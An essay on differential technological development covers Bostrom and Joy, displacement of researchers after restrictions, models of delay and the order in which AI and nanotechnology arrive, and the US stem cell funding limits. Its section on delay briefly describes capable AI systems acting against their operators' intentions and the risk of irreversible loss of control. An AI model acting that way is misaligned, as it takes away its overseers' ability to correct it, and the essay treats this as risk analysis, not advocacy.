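# Differential technological development, and whether restricting one field shifts attention to another

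## Differential development and the question of displacement

Differential technological development is a strategy for reducing the dangers of new technology by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Its supporters want to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. A vaccine that exists before anyone can engineer the virus it stops does much more good than the same vaccine ten years later. The strategy comes from the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A more familiar example is climate policy, in which governments have advanced low-emission energy so that it can replace fossil fuels.

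Slowing a technology usually requires a restriction, such as a law, a treaty, a moratorium or a limit on funding. The scientists affected look for other work, investors for other companies and campaigners for other causes, and some may end up in a more dangerous field. Anyone who proposes to restrict biotechnology, or nanotechnology (the construction of materials and machines at the scale of atoms and molecules), therefore has to show that the restriction would slow the dangerous work and say where the people and money it frees would go. Some might move into artificial intelligence (AI).

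### Bostrom's proposal

The idea is much older than the name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds it in the school of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, whose members tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to defend themselves. Nielsen (2024) points out that the term came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. Bostrom wanted to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up that of beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

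Bostrom's reason was that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world has many autonomous powers and limited surveillance, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories, so nobody can fully enforce a ban on them. How much this matters depends on the damage that one violation can do. Bostrom allowed that an imperfectly enforced rule may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single release of a microscopic robot that copies itself in the natural environment could be terminal. On his account, policy can still affect the rate at which technologies develop and perhaps their sequence.

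Nanotechnology was his leading example. He expected a destructive self-replicating machine to be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, which would leave a period of vulnerability before the defence was ready. He wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers, since a technology that many share is extremely hard to contain. In biotechnology he wanted to promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological warfare agents and the means of delivering them. He counted work that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, with an exception for countries "we identify as responsible", whose lead over potential enemies he considered an advantage. That exception is a weakness in his proposal, since every government will interpret it in its own favour.

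### Relinquishment and the completion conjecture

Two years earlier Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had proposed something more drastic in "Why the future doesn't need us", an essay in the magazine *Wired* about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. His main fear, The Register (2000) reported, was destructive self-replication, which he considered more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. His remedy, which he called relinquishment, was to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (Los Angeles Times, *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*).

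Joy and Bostrom shared much of the diagnosis but differed over where to intervene. Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge itself, whereas Bostrom's definition concerns implementation and leaves protective research free to move ahead. The difference matters most when the same knowledge serves both attack and defence. Glenn Reynolds, a board member of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, made this point against Joy in a passage included in the institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*. He argued that dangerous uses may have the advantage while nanotechnology is young but that people can probably contain them once it matures, so limits that hold back constructive work could prolong the period of vulnerability.

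Other critics doubted that relinquishment could work at all. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) regarded the developments as inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, describes nanotechnology as the end result of a general trend towards miniaturisation, which many separate projects pursue for different purposes. It argues that abandoning so broad an area would only drive the work underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation. Even some nanotechnologists defended narrower forms of relinquishment. The Foresight Institute's *fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* describes a guideline under which nanotechnologists would agree not to develop physical entities that can replicate in a natural environment, while the rest of the field would stay open.

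The charge that relinquishment is futile rests on a general claim about technology, which Bostrom (2009) stated precisely in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not apply to a civilisation that collapses or gives up research altogether. It also concerns capabilities, and a capability can be reached by more than one technical path. Bostrom thought that a neglected capability would eventually be reached by an indirect route, or that general progress in instruments and understanding would make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort would succeed.

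Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of effort ever reaches it, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research continues elsewhere. Joy's proposal, read as a permanent solution, depends on the second possibility being true of the capabilities he feared. History gives little reason to expect this. Sandberg surveyed attempts to control technologies from margarine to nuclear weapons and judged that none of the bans had been completely effective, though some had held well where the equipment was large and visible or few people wanted the product. These cases cannot establish the conjecture, because they cover decades or at most a few centuries and the conjecture has no time limit. Sandberg treats the prospect of world-ending technologies as a good reason to try to stop the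 conjecture from coming true.

Differential development does not depend on the conjecture being strictly true, only on the weaker premise that a restriction is more likely to delay a capability than to prevent it permanently. Bostrom stated explicitly that the results of obtaining every important capability may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and that having a capability does not imply using it. Delay can also do harm, because some dangers occur once, when a new technology arrives (step risk), while others accumulate for as long as a dangerous condition lasts (state risk).

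### Four classes of technology

"Dangerous" and "beneficial" are too coarse for choosing what to fund. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues proposed that governments and other funders treat technologies as a portfolio whose members affect one another, and use the relative timing of their development to reduce specific risks. They renamed the approach in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). In a post announcing the preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues defined four classes of technology.

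A risk-increasing technology damages society insidiously, as a coal-fired power station does, or through its potential to cause a catastrophe. A safety technology, such as carbon capture equipment fitted to a power station, reduces the harm by modifying the risky technology itself. A defensive technology reduces the harm without modifying its source. Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the basic technology of the car alone, but manufacturers build both into the car, so one could as easily call them safety technologies. A cyclist's helmet is a clearer example of a defensive technology. A substitute technology serves the same purpose as the risky one by different means, as a solar panel does when it replaces electricity from coal.

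Bostrom's examples fit this scheme fairly easily. Vaccines and protective gear are defensive. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture" would be a safety technology. Under it, a nanomachine would have to fetch the codes for copying itself from a secure central server, so it could not replicate without permission.

Sandbrink and colleagues include lower risk in their definition of a substitute, but people who lose access to one technology will take whatever does the job, whether or not it is safer. Even approved replacements carry their own risks. *The low‐carbon risk society* lists twelve risk trade-offs each for solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-efficiency retrofits. The term "substitute" is therefore better used for anything that serves the same purpose, with its safety treated as a separate question.

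Using these classes also requires knowing in advance where a technology belongs, which can be difficult. In a case from Bostrom's 2002 paper, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a modified mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half of the vaccinated ones. Before the experiment, a funder would have classified the project as pest control. Sandbrink and colleagues accept this difficulty. Their approach requires the ability to anticipate impacts and to alter timing, and they claim only that both are sometimes possible.

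### What moves after a restriction

If a group of governments bans one line of research in biotechnology, four things can move. The technical route can change, because people who wanted the product look for a permitted way to achieve the same end. In electronics, Sandberg notes, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all work as switches, so a ban on one would have sent engineers to another. Researchers can retrain or take their skills to a new employer. Public grants and private investment can also move, and Sandberg observes that academic research follows funding "readily (perhaps too readily)". Finally, scrutiny can move, meaning the attention that the public, the press, campaigners, legislators and regulators pay to a field's risks.

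The claim that restricting biotechnology would "shift attention to AI" is too ambiguous to guide policy. If "attention" means engineers and investors, the shift speeds up AI, and the most capable systems arrive sooner, possibly before anyone knows how to make them safe. If it means critics and regulators, the shift probably slows the riskiest work or makes developers take more care. Both shifts might follow the same ban, and the effect on risk would then depend on their relative size.

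Each kind of movement can also have different effects. A biologist who leaves a banned project may join a team that makes AI systems more powerful, or one that tests them for dangerous behaviour. A legislator who has just debated genetics policy may write a useful rule for AI or a useless one. Judging the effect of displacement therefore requires knowing what people do after they move, as well as how many move.

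Displacement here means the movement of people, money or scrutiny from a restricted field into a different field because of the restriction. It is easily confused with leakage, in which the restricted work itself continues in another country, under another funder or in secret. Bostrom was describing leakage when he asked whether anyone would be safer if most countries outlawed a destructive form of nanotechnology and a few less scrupulous ones continued developing it. Sandberg's account of embryonic stem cells gives a milder example. In 1996 the Dickey-Wicker amendment barred US federal research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private funders continued to support stem cell research, and individual states funded it to keep it from moving overseas.

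Leakage reduces the gain from a restriction by preserving some of the danger it was supposed to remove. Displacement changes the danger in another field, which can add to the gain or subtract from it. Leakage also leaves fewer resources for displacement, since a laboratory that continues its work abroad has no staff to spare for AI. A strict ban with few loopholes might therefore cause less leakage and more displacement than a lax one.

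Even if researchers clearly move from one field to another after a restriction, that does not prove the restriction displaced them. They may leave biology because a restriction has closed off their work (push), or because another field offers better pay, quicker results or more interesting problems (pull). A rapidly growing field draws people from both restricted and unrestricted fields. If a hundred biologists take jobs in AI in the year after a ban, and eighty would have gone anyway, the ban has displaced twenty. Investigators cannot directly observe how many would have gone anyway, so they have to estimate the number, for instance from how many people left a similar field that faced no ban.

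The claim that curbing biotechnology or nanotechnology would turn attention to AI remains mostly implicit. Bostrom did not make it when he set out differential development in 2002, but his preferences bear on it. He wanted superintelligence, an artificial intellect far beyond the human one, to come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help with other dangers and shorten the period without adequate defences. He might therefore have welcomed a shift of talent from nanotechnology into AI. Someone who thinks that AI poses the larger dangers, and that methods for controlling it need more time, would consider the same shift harmful.

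Joy's plan would have left less room for such a shift because it covered robotics as well as genetics and nanotechnology. The problem is greater for restrictions that close one field and leave its neighbours open. Among critics of relinquishment, the Foresight Institute's piece on fine-grained relinquishment comes closest to raising it, describing a broad campaign of that kind as a distraction from vital work. The piece is concerned with attention, but it does not predict that a ban would send biologists or their critics into AI.

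Sandberg does state premises from which one could derive the prediction, namely that research follows funding and that technologies that arrive early tend to gain a head start in investment and shape the attitudes and regulations that later ones meet. But these premises do not show that AI in particular would receive what biotechnology loses. A geneticist whose project has stopped may find another problem in genetics, and the agency that funded the project may be allowed to fund only biology.

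## Why the order in which technologies arrive affects risk

If a restriction moved researchers from nanotechnology into AI, it would probably bring AI forward and set nanotechnology back. Whether that helps depends on which technology should come first. Yudkowsky (2008), an early researcher on the safety of advanced AI, considered this question in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He thought the answer depended on whether AI would help people deal with nanotechnology and whether nanotechnology would help them deal with AI, and had little to do with the intrinsic difficulty of the two risks.

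He expected AI to help solve nearly any other problem, provided that its makers had given it goals that are good for humanity and that it would keep as it improved itself. He expected advanced nanotechnology to give no such help with AI. It would make enormously powerful computers possible, which would make AI easier to build but not easier to build safely. People who survived nanotechnology would also still have to deal with AI. All else being equal, he wanted safe AI to come first.

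Bostrom had preferred the same order in 2002, partly because he thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. He allowed one exception, since superintelligence might be safer if it came from uploading, the transfer of a human mind from a brain to a computer, and nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. Yudkowsky doubted that uploading could come before AI, because any technology able to scan a brain neuron by neuron would come with far more computing power than AI requires, so somebody would probably have built AI already.

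### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a step risk of 20%, meaning a one-time chance of catastrophe when it arrives. Nanotechnology has a step risk of 10% if it comes first, but 2% if safe AI already exists and can help build defences. If AI comes first, the chance of surviving both arrivals is 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784, so the total risk is 21.6%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the total risk is 28%.

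AI's 20% risk appears in both calculations, so it doesn't affect which order is safer, however large it is. The advantage of developing AI first comes entirely from the fall in nanotechnology's risk from 10% to 2%. If safe AI did nothing to reduce that risk, the total would be 28% either way. Yudkowsky expected a large reduction because defence is usually harder than attack. Guns preceded bulletproof vests by centuries, and no shield can yet deflect a nuclear explosion. Without help from something much more capable than human engineers, people might wait a long time for a defence against self-replicating machines.

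This comparison assumes, questionably, that AI is equally dangerous whether it arrives before or after nanotechnology. If AI came first, people would have less time to prepare for it. If that raised its risk from 20% to more than about 26.5%, developing AI first would no longer be safer. But nanotechnology could also make AI more dangerous by supplying better computers. If it raised AI's risk to 25%, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 32.5%.

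The example also assumes that both technologies will eventually arrive, as Bostrom's completion conjecture implies. If people could give up AI for good, they would face only nanotechnology's 10% risk, which is better than either order. Yudkowsky considered giving up AI for good unrealistic. He argued that a small group can speed up a desirable technology on its own, whereas slowing a dangerous one takes a large majority and halting it usually takes everybody. He recommended asking how much people could speed up or slow down each technology, and choosing an order within those limits.

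McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, discussed two ways to make AI arrive before nanotechnology and other dangerous technologies. The first, which he called reordering, is to speed up AI. Its main problem is that it leaves less time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals that people intend. The second is to slow the other technologies while leaving AI's schedule alone or slowing AI too. Restricting nanotechnology looks like the second, safer method, but if it moves enough talent into AI, it will speed up AI and carry the risk of the first.

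### The value of delay

If preparation makes AI safer, that is a reason to delay it, but other dangers build up during the wait. Bostrom called these state risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and distinguished them from step risks, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls "transition risks". McAleese gives asteroid strikes and nuclear war as examples of state risks. Neither is likely in any one year, but the chance of escaping both shrinks as the years pass. A safe superintelligence might end such risks, so delaying it could leave people exposed to them for longer.

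A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Let *t* be the number of years of preparation before AI arrives, and let AI's step risk be 0.2·exp(−0.1*t*). It starts at 20% and falls by a little under a tenth of its value each year. Other dangers add a state risk of 0.3% a year until AI arrives, and safe AI then ends them. The chance of surviving both the wait and the arrival is

S(*t*) = exp(−0.003*t*) × (1 − 0.2·exp(−0.1*t*)).

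With no delay, the chance of survival is 80%. A ten-year delay raises it to 89.9%, and it peaks at about 91.6% with a 19-year delay. With a 50-year delay it falls to 86%, because preparation has by then removed nearly all of AI's risk while the other dangers continue to accumulate. A delay of more than about 74 years would be worse than no delay.

The best delay ends when another year of preparation would remove as much risk as another year of waiting would add. It equals ln[*a*(*k* + *r*)/*r*]/*k*, where *a* is AI's initial risk, *k* is the rate at which preparation reduces that risk, and *r* is the yearly state risk. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

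| AI's initial risk | Rate of decline per year | State risk per year | Best delay | Total risk with that delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.3% | 19 years | 8.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.1% | 30 years | 3.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% | 8 years | 16.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.3% | 5 years | 4.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.3% | 28 years | 10.8% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.3% | 25 years | 12.5% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.3% | none | 20.0% |

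The best delay gets shorter as the state risk rises and longer as the risk from AI rises. If preparation reduces AI's risk by 5% of its value each year instead of 10%, the best delay is also longer, because the same improvement takes more time. But below about 1.2% a year, preparation no longer makes up for the state risk, and waiting becomes pointless.

Published estimates differ widely on how much delaying a technology changes the total risk. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics, he put the state risk, which builds up during a delay, at 0.003% per year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk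 as it adds. McAleese concluded that people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk.

Other step risks make such a long delay much less attractive. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other new technologies add up to about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is about 0.08 percentage points a year, still far below McAleese's one point. But the risk will not be spread evenly, because each danger begins when the technology arrives. McAleese expected further delay to do more harm than good once alignment research had produced most of what it could.

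Beckstead (2015), in *Differential Technological Development*, used similar reasoning but leaned towards the opposite conclusion. Writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, he used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, with AI contributing five points. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 and assumed that safe AI would make the remaining non-AI risk negligible. Bringing AI forward by a year would then remove about 0.16 points of risk. He supposed, for illustration, that 20 more years of safety research would halve AI's risk, so losing a year of research would add 0.125 points. On these figures, faster AI would slightly reduce the total risk.

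A year of preparation is worth eight times as much in McAleese's figures as in Beckstead's illustration, and neither number was measured. Beckstead also had little confidence in the survey and suspected that its participants were unusually worried. He concluded only that the net effect of faster AI was unclear.

Beckstead points out that if AI would arrive in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing in 2060, speeding up AI does nothing about the dangers of the manufacturing, because AI would come first anyway. By the same reasoning, if AI were delayed by five years, it would still arrive in time to help with those dangers. Even a small shift in timing changes exposure to state risks, but it changes a step risk from another technology mainly when the two arrivals are close enough to swap order. If AI was already far ahead, a restriction on nanotechnology that sent people into AI would therefore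 bring little benefit from reordering, and would still leave less time to prepare for AI.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) counts AI itself as a source of state risk, because the longer a company operates a capable system, the more chances the system has to act against the company's intentions. Each advance to a stronger system adds step risk. A pause halts the advances but leaves the existing systems running. Slowing down only postpones the same advances, and the company spends more months exposed to state risk along the way. In Gan's model, delay helps only if people use the time to learn how to make AI safer.

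Gan's numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, a company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At that pace, the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI is 75%. Gan considers a company that first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then follows the original development schedule. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and can keep using most of the rest for safety research. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

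This plan keeps the monthly risk to about 1% and delays no milestone by more than a year, the time a rival would need to catch up. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could meet both limits. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured this productivity, so the calculation is more useful for showing what a pause would have to achieve than for predicting what it would actually achieve.

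### Technology coupling

Choosing the order in which technologies arrive assumes that one can advance without another. Technology coupling, in which progress in one technology tends to bring progress in another, limits how far this is possible. Computer hardware is the standard example. Yudkowsky argued that more computing power reduces how much someone needs to understand to build AI, but does not make the AI safer. He therefore considered faster computers a net harm, even though they are not dangerous in themselves.

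Bostrom took a more favourable view of computers in 2002. He listed information technology among those that people should pursue vigorously, because it can make them collectively more intelligent and make necessary regulation easier to enforce. In Gan's model, extra computers can help safety indirectly, because a company that keeps to a fixed development schedule then needs a smaller share of its computers for capability research and can give a larger share to safety research. When Yudkowsky wrote, by his own account, safety was absent from the AI research community's picture of the field. His argument still applies where companies use the extra computers to develop AI faster.

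Coupling can also reduce or reverse the benefit of a delay. McAleese describes a "hardware overhang", in which powerful computers are so cheap and plentiful that many organisations could run advanced AI as soon as someone worked out how to build it. If a government held back AI research while chips continued to improve, many more groups could be able to build superintelligence when the delay ended, some of them too small to afford a safety team. They would also be harder to inspect and more likely to race one another. In the model of delay, AI's step risk would then fall more slowly than 10% a year and might even rise. McAleese considered slowing hardware as well, but chip makers have strong incentives to improve their products.

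*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quotes at length a 1955 article in which the mathematician John von Neumann argued that technologies are so intertwined that only ending all technological progress could hold back a harmful one in the long run. Attempts to separate secret military science from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time, and he expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to break down within a decade.

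Clancy replied that a few years may be enough. If AI is about to transform society and might bring strategies against engineered viruses, delaying those viruses by several years could be very valuable. Von Neumann's estimate of how long a protective technology can stay ahead is compatible with this, because the ordering argument only requires the technology to stay ahead until the defences are in place.

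AI's effect on biology complicates the argument for developing AI first. Clancy notes that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the laboratory work rather than access to materials, and that AI could make this work easier by acting as a tutor. He cites an early demonstration with language models, which critics faulted for not comparing the models with an ordinary search engine. In the ordering example, safe AI reduces the danger from nanotechnology as soon as it arrives. In practice, many less capable systems come first, and they may help attackers for years before anyone has an AI that can organise a defence. Developing AI before biotechnology could therefore make biotechnology more dangerous for a time, even if the eventual superintelligence is safe.

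### When the protection needs the danger

Some protective technologies depend on the dangerous technology they protect against. A laboratory cannot test a vaccine against a virus that nobody has identified, and engineers cannot fit a safety device to a machine that nobody has designed. In such cases, slowing the dangerous technology also slows the protection, so a delay that may seem sensible before the danger appears leaves people waiting longer for protection once it does.

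The objection that some protections depend on dangerous technologies does not defeat differential development, but it makes technologies harder to classify. A funder would have to count the protection a dangerous technology makes possible as one of its benefits, and would want to know whether that protection needs the finished technology or only an early, limited version. For example, researchers can develop a vaccine from samples of a virus without waiting for an epidemic.

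AI safety research depends partly on progress in AI itself. McAleese expects alignment research to become more useful as superintelligence approaches, because researchers will know better which techniques its builders will use and will have more capable systems to experiment on. A pause in AI development shortly before superintelligence could therefore help safety research more than an equally long pause earlier.

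In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) found that the best strategy under many settings of his models was to move quickly until general AI is possible, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Gan also allows for safety research becoming more productive with time, but adds that waiting leaves no protection against earlier hazards and that a late pause cannot undo a breach of the monthly risk limit that has already happened. A late pause also requires companies to stop when they are closest to success, which is when a rival has most to gain by continuing.

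Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accepts much more risk than his earlier work on existential risk would suggest, mostly because it takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. They will all die without some great medical advance, so he compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On this view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. When he posted the paper online, he said he had originally planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk as well, but had left it for future work.

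Someone who also cares about the generations that an extinction would prevent will want a longer delay, because the loss is much larger. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The disagreement is mainly about values and would remain even if both sides agreed on the probabilities. Values also affect who can be trusted with the decision. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques may then tempt them to deploy AI earlier, which would undo part of the gain in safety.

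### General progress and Clancy's model

The argument about ordering applies to particular pairs of technologies, and most research does not belong to such a pair. For other research, Beckstead described a default presumption at Open Philanthropy that economic and technological development is good. The organisation had little confidence that it could predict how a field would affect catastrophic risk, so it wanted strong reasons before departing from that presumption, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. However, a presumption based on past benefits is a poor guide to an unprecedented danger. In a report written while he was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, Clancy tried to work out how large such a danger would have to be to override the presumption.

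Clancy asked whether a philanthropist should try to speed up science as a whole, given that faster science would also bring forward the day when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. He called the period after that day the "time of perils". He compared the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause delays the time of perils by a year, but it also leaves later generations with somewhat lower incomes and shorter lives.

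Clancy began with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. An extra year of science gives the child an additional risk *d* of dying in a biological catastrophe, and if the child dies the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. The benefits of science take so long to arrive that only the grandchild receives them. He estimated that they raise the value of the grandchild's life by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The loss equals the gain when *d* ≈ 0.19%. If the time of perils adds less than that to the yearly risk of death, the parent should want science to continue.

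The full model extends this to all later generations. Clancy assumed that the dangers begin in about 15 years and spread across the world at once, whereas the benefits of research take 74 years on average to reach an ordinary person. He also discounted the future by 2% a year for the chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply. Several of these assumptions favour a pause, yet the break-even value barely changed, at 0.15% in his basic model and 0.13% in a version that treats health more realistically. The lower figure is roughly equivalent to the worldwide excess deaths of the 2021 pandemic year recurring every year.

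To estimate the actual danger, Clancy used a 2022 forecasting tournament of specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a proven record on short-term questions. The two groups debated each other and still disagreed strongly. Clancy derived the following values from their answers, using the more realistic health model for the benefits.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
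|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Value of a dollar spent on science, relative to giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year | 68 times | 48 times |
| Yearly risk of human extinction in the time of perils | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the long-term future above which a pause is better | about 19,000 years of the world's present welfare | about 95 years |

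Without any time of perils, a dollar spent on science would do 69 times as much good as the gift. Even on the experts' forecast, deaths in survivable catastrophes remove less than a third of that benefit. Extinction changes the result because it also destroys everything that would have come later. On the experts' figures, anyone who values the future at more than about a century of life at its present level should prefer the pause. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is about 19,000 years.

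The choice between the two forecasts therefore matters more than anything else in the model, but there is little evidence to guide it. The tournament had only 14 biosecurity experts, and their estimate of extinction risk was about 140 times that of the superforecasters. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters' estimate. He also examined a case in which the dangerous knowledge has already been published and only the tools to apply it are missing. In that case, pausing science would not delay the danger, and continuing would be better at any level of danger short of certain death.

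Clancy's result supports the presumption in favour of progress for most purposes but sets a definite limit on it. A funder cannot use it to decide which fields to hold back, because his model speeds up or stops all of science together. His opening scenario is closer to the ordering problem. AI advances mainly in companies and biology mainly in universities, so a programme that improves universities might speed up biology while leaving AI unchanged. Terrorists could then acquire new weapons before AI had provided a defence. Restricting academic biology would have the opposite effect on the order, provided it did not also hold back vaccines.

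Speeding up all of science might also reduce risk. The experts' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity will fall from 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13% in the second half of the century, even without an AI transformation. If scientific progress causes that decline, faster science would bring forward both the start and the end of the dangerous period and make it shorter. Clancy found some support for this in the history of medical research, which shifted quickly towards AIDS in the 1980s and towards Covid-19 in 2020. In both cases, though, the research followed the disease, which would be too late for a virus that could end civilisation.

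## What happens inside a field when it is restricted

Models of timing such as Clancy's assume a complete pause, in which science stops for a year and the danger arrives a year later. Real restrictions leave gaps, and researchers look for them. Before asking whether a restriction on biology would send scientists into AI, one has to find out how far it binds, meaning how much it changes what people would otherwise do.

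When a field is restricted, the affected work can stop for good, pause until the restriction ends, or continue under another funder, in another country or in secret. If it stops for good, people and money become available for other work. A pause may not free them, since a laboratory head who expects to resume next year will try to keep the team together. Work that continues frees hardly anyone, and it sometimes takes more resources than before because the laboratory has to duplicate its equipment or hide what it is doing.

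These outcomes limit how many researchers a restriction can shift to other fields. Suppose 1,000 researchers would have worked on a topic, and a restriction stops 300 of them while the other 700 find a new funder or a foreign partner. If 200 of the 300 turn to a different problem in the same discipline, at most 100 can move to other fields, including AI. A forecast that assumed all 1,000 would switch fields would overstate the shift at least tenfold.

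### The US limits on embryonic stem cell funding

Economists have studied in unusual detail the limits that the United States placed on federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body, and the research is controversial because scientists obtain them from embryos. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, with money from a biotechnology company. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could support research only on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep growing in the laboratory. States, companies and donors could still fund any of this research.

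Whether Bush's policy was a restriction depends on the comparison. It was generous compared with past spending, because the government had never before paid for research on these cells. But in 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had published rules that would have allowed grants, and many scientists expected more than Bush gave them. The approved lines were also less useful than they first appeared. According to *A Brief History of induced Pluripotent Stem (iPS) cell research*, published by California's stem cell agency (CIRM), 64 lines were eligible in 2001 and eleven were later in use.

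*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates what American scientists would have published without the policy. It starts from 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and counts the later papers that cited them each year, separating those with a lead address in the United States from the rest. It does the same for founding papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that was also a 1998 American breakthrough in cell biology but faced no new restriction.

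The comparison removes the effect of trends common to both fields, such as the spread of science to more countries. Suppose American scientists wrote 100 papers for every 100 written abroad in both fields before the policy. If they later wrote 90 for every 100 in RNA interference but only 45 for every 100 in stem cells, the shortfall would be 50%, because 45 is half of 90. This design, called difference-in-differences, gives the effect of the policy only if the ratio of American to foreign papers would otherwise have changed by the same proportion in both fields.

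On this measure, American stem cell research fell 59% short in 2002 and 2003 but only 29% short between 2004 and 2007. By 2007, Furman and colleagues could no longer statistically distinguish the gap from zero. Yearly estimates from 16 founding papers are noisy, so this doesn't show that the gap had closed, but it had clearly narrowed.

Furman and colleagues estimate that American output was already about 51% below the expected level in 2001, although Bush only announced the policy that August and papers usually appear six months to a year after a project begins. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put pending grant applications on hold. Apparently, a restriction can reduce research before it is imposed if people expect it. They concede that uncertainty may also explain part of the later decline.

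Some of the measured loss may also have come from growth abroad. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave their countries an opening in regenerative medicine. Such expansion would lower the American share even if no American scientist had left the field.

Scientists with other sources of money recovered best. At the 25 leading research universities, the average shortfall was about 33%, and output had almost fully recovered by the end of the period. Elsewhere in the United States, the shortfall was about 46% and recovery was incomplete. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 but showed no effect afterwards.

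State money came too late to start the recovery. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004, but no state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005, when output had already been rising for more than a year. The state programmes mattered more later. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found that publication trends in states with and without such funding were similar until about 2007 and then diverged sharply. California eventually produced 30% of American publications on human embryonic stem cells, and Massachusetts 12%.

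Vakili and colleagues counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and concluded that the federal limits had no significant effect on the total number of American papers. For each group of countries, they compared its share of these papers with its share of papers in two unrestricted fields.

| Share of world publications | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
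| United States (federal funding limits) | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Only 42 papers on these cells appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a large early shortfall hardly affects the total through 2010. Both sets of figures are consistent with a delay of a few years followed by recovery.

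The last row of the table suggests a much stronger effect from restrictive national rules, which usually made the research itself illegal. Countries with such rules produced less than half the share of embryonic stem cell papers expected from their other work. Germany and Japan each produced 4% of embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 8% and 9% of research on other stem cells. Their scientists could not avoid the rules by finding a private donor. But countries that ban this research may also have fewer scientists who want to do it, so the bans may not account for the whole difference.

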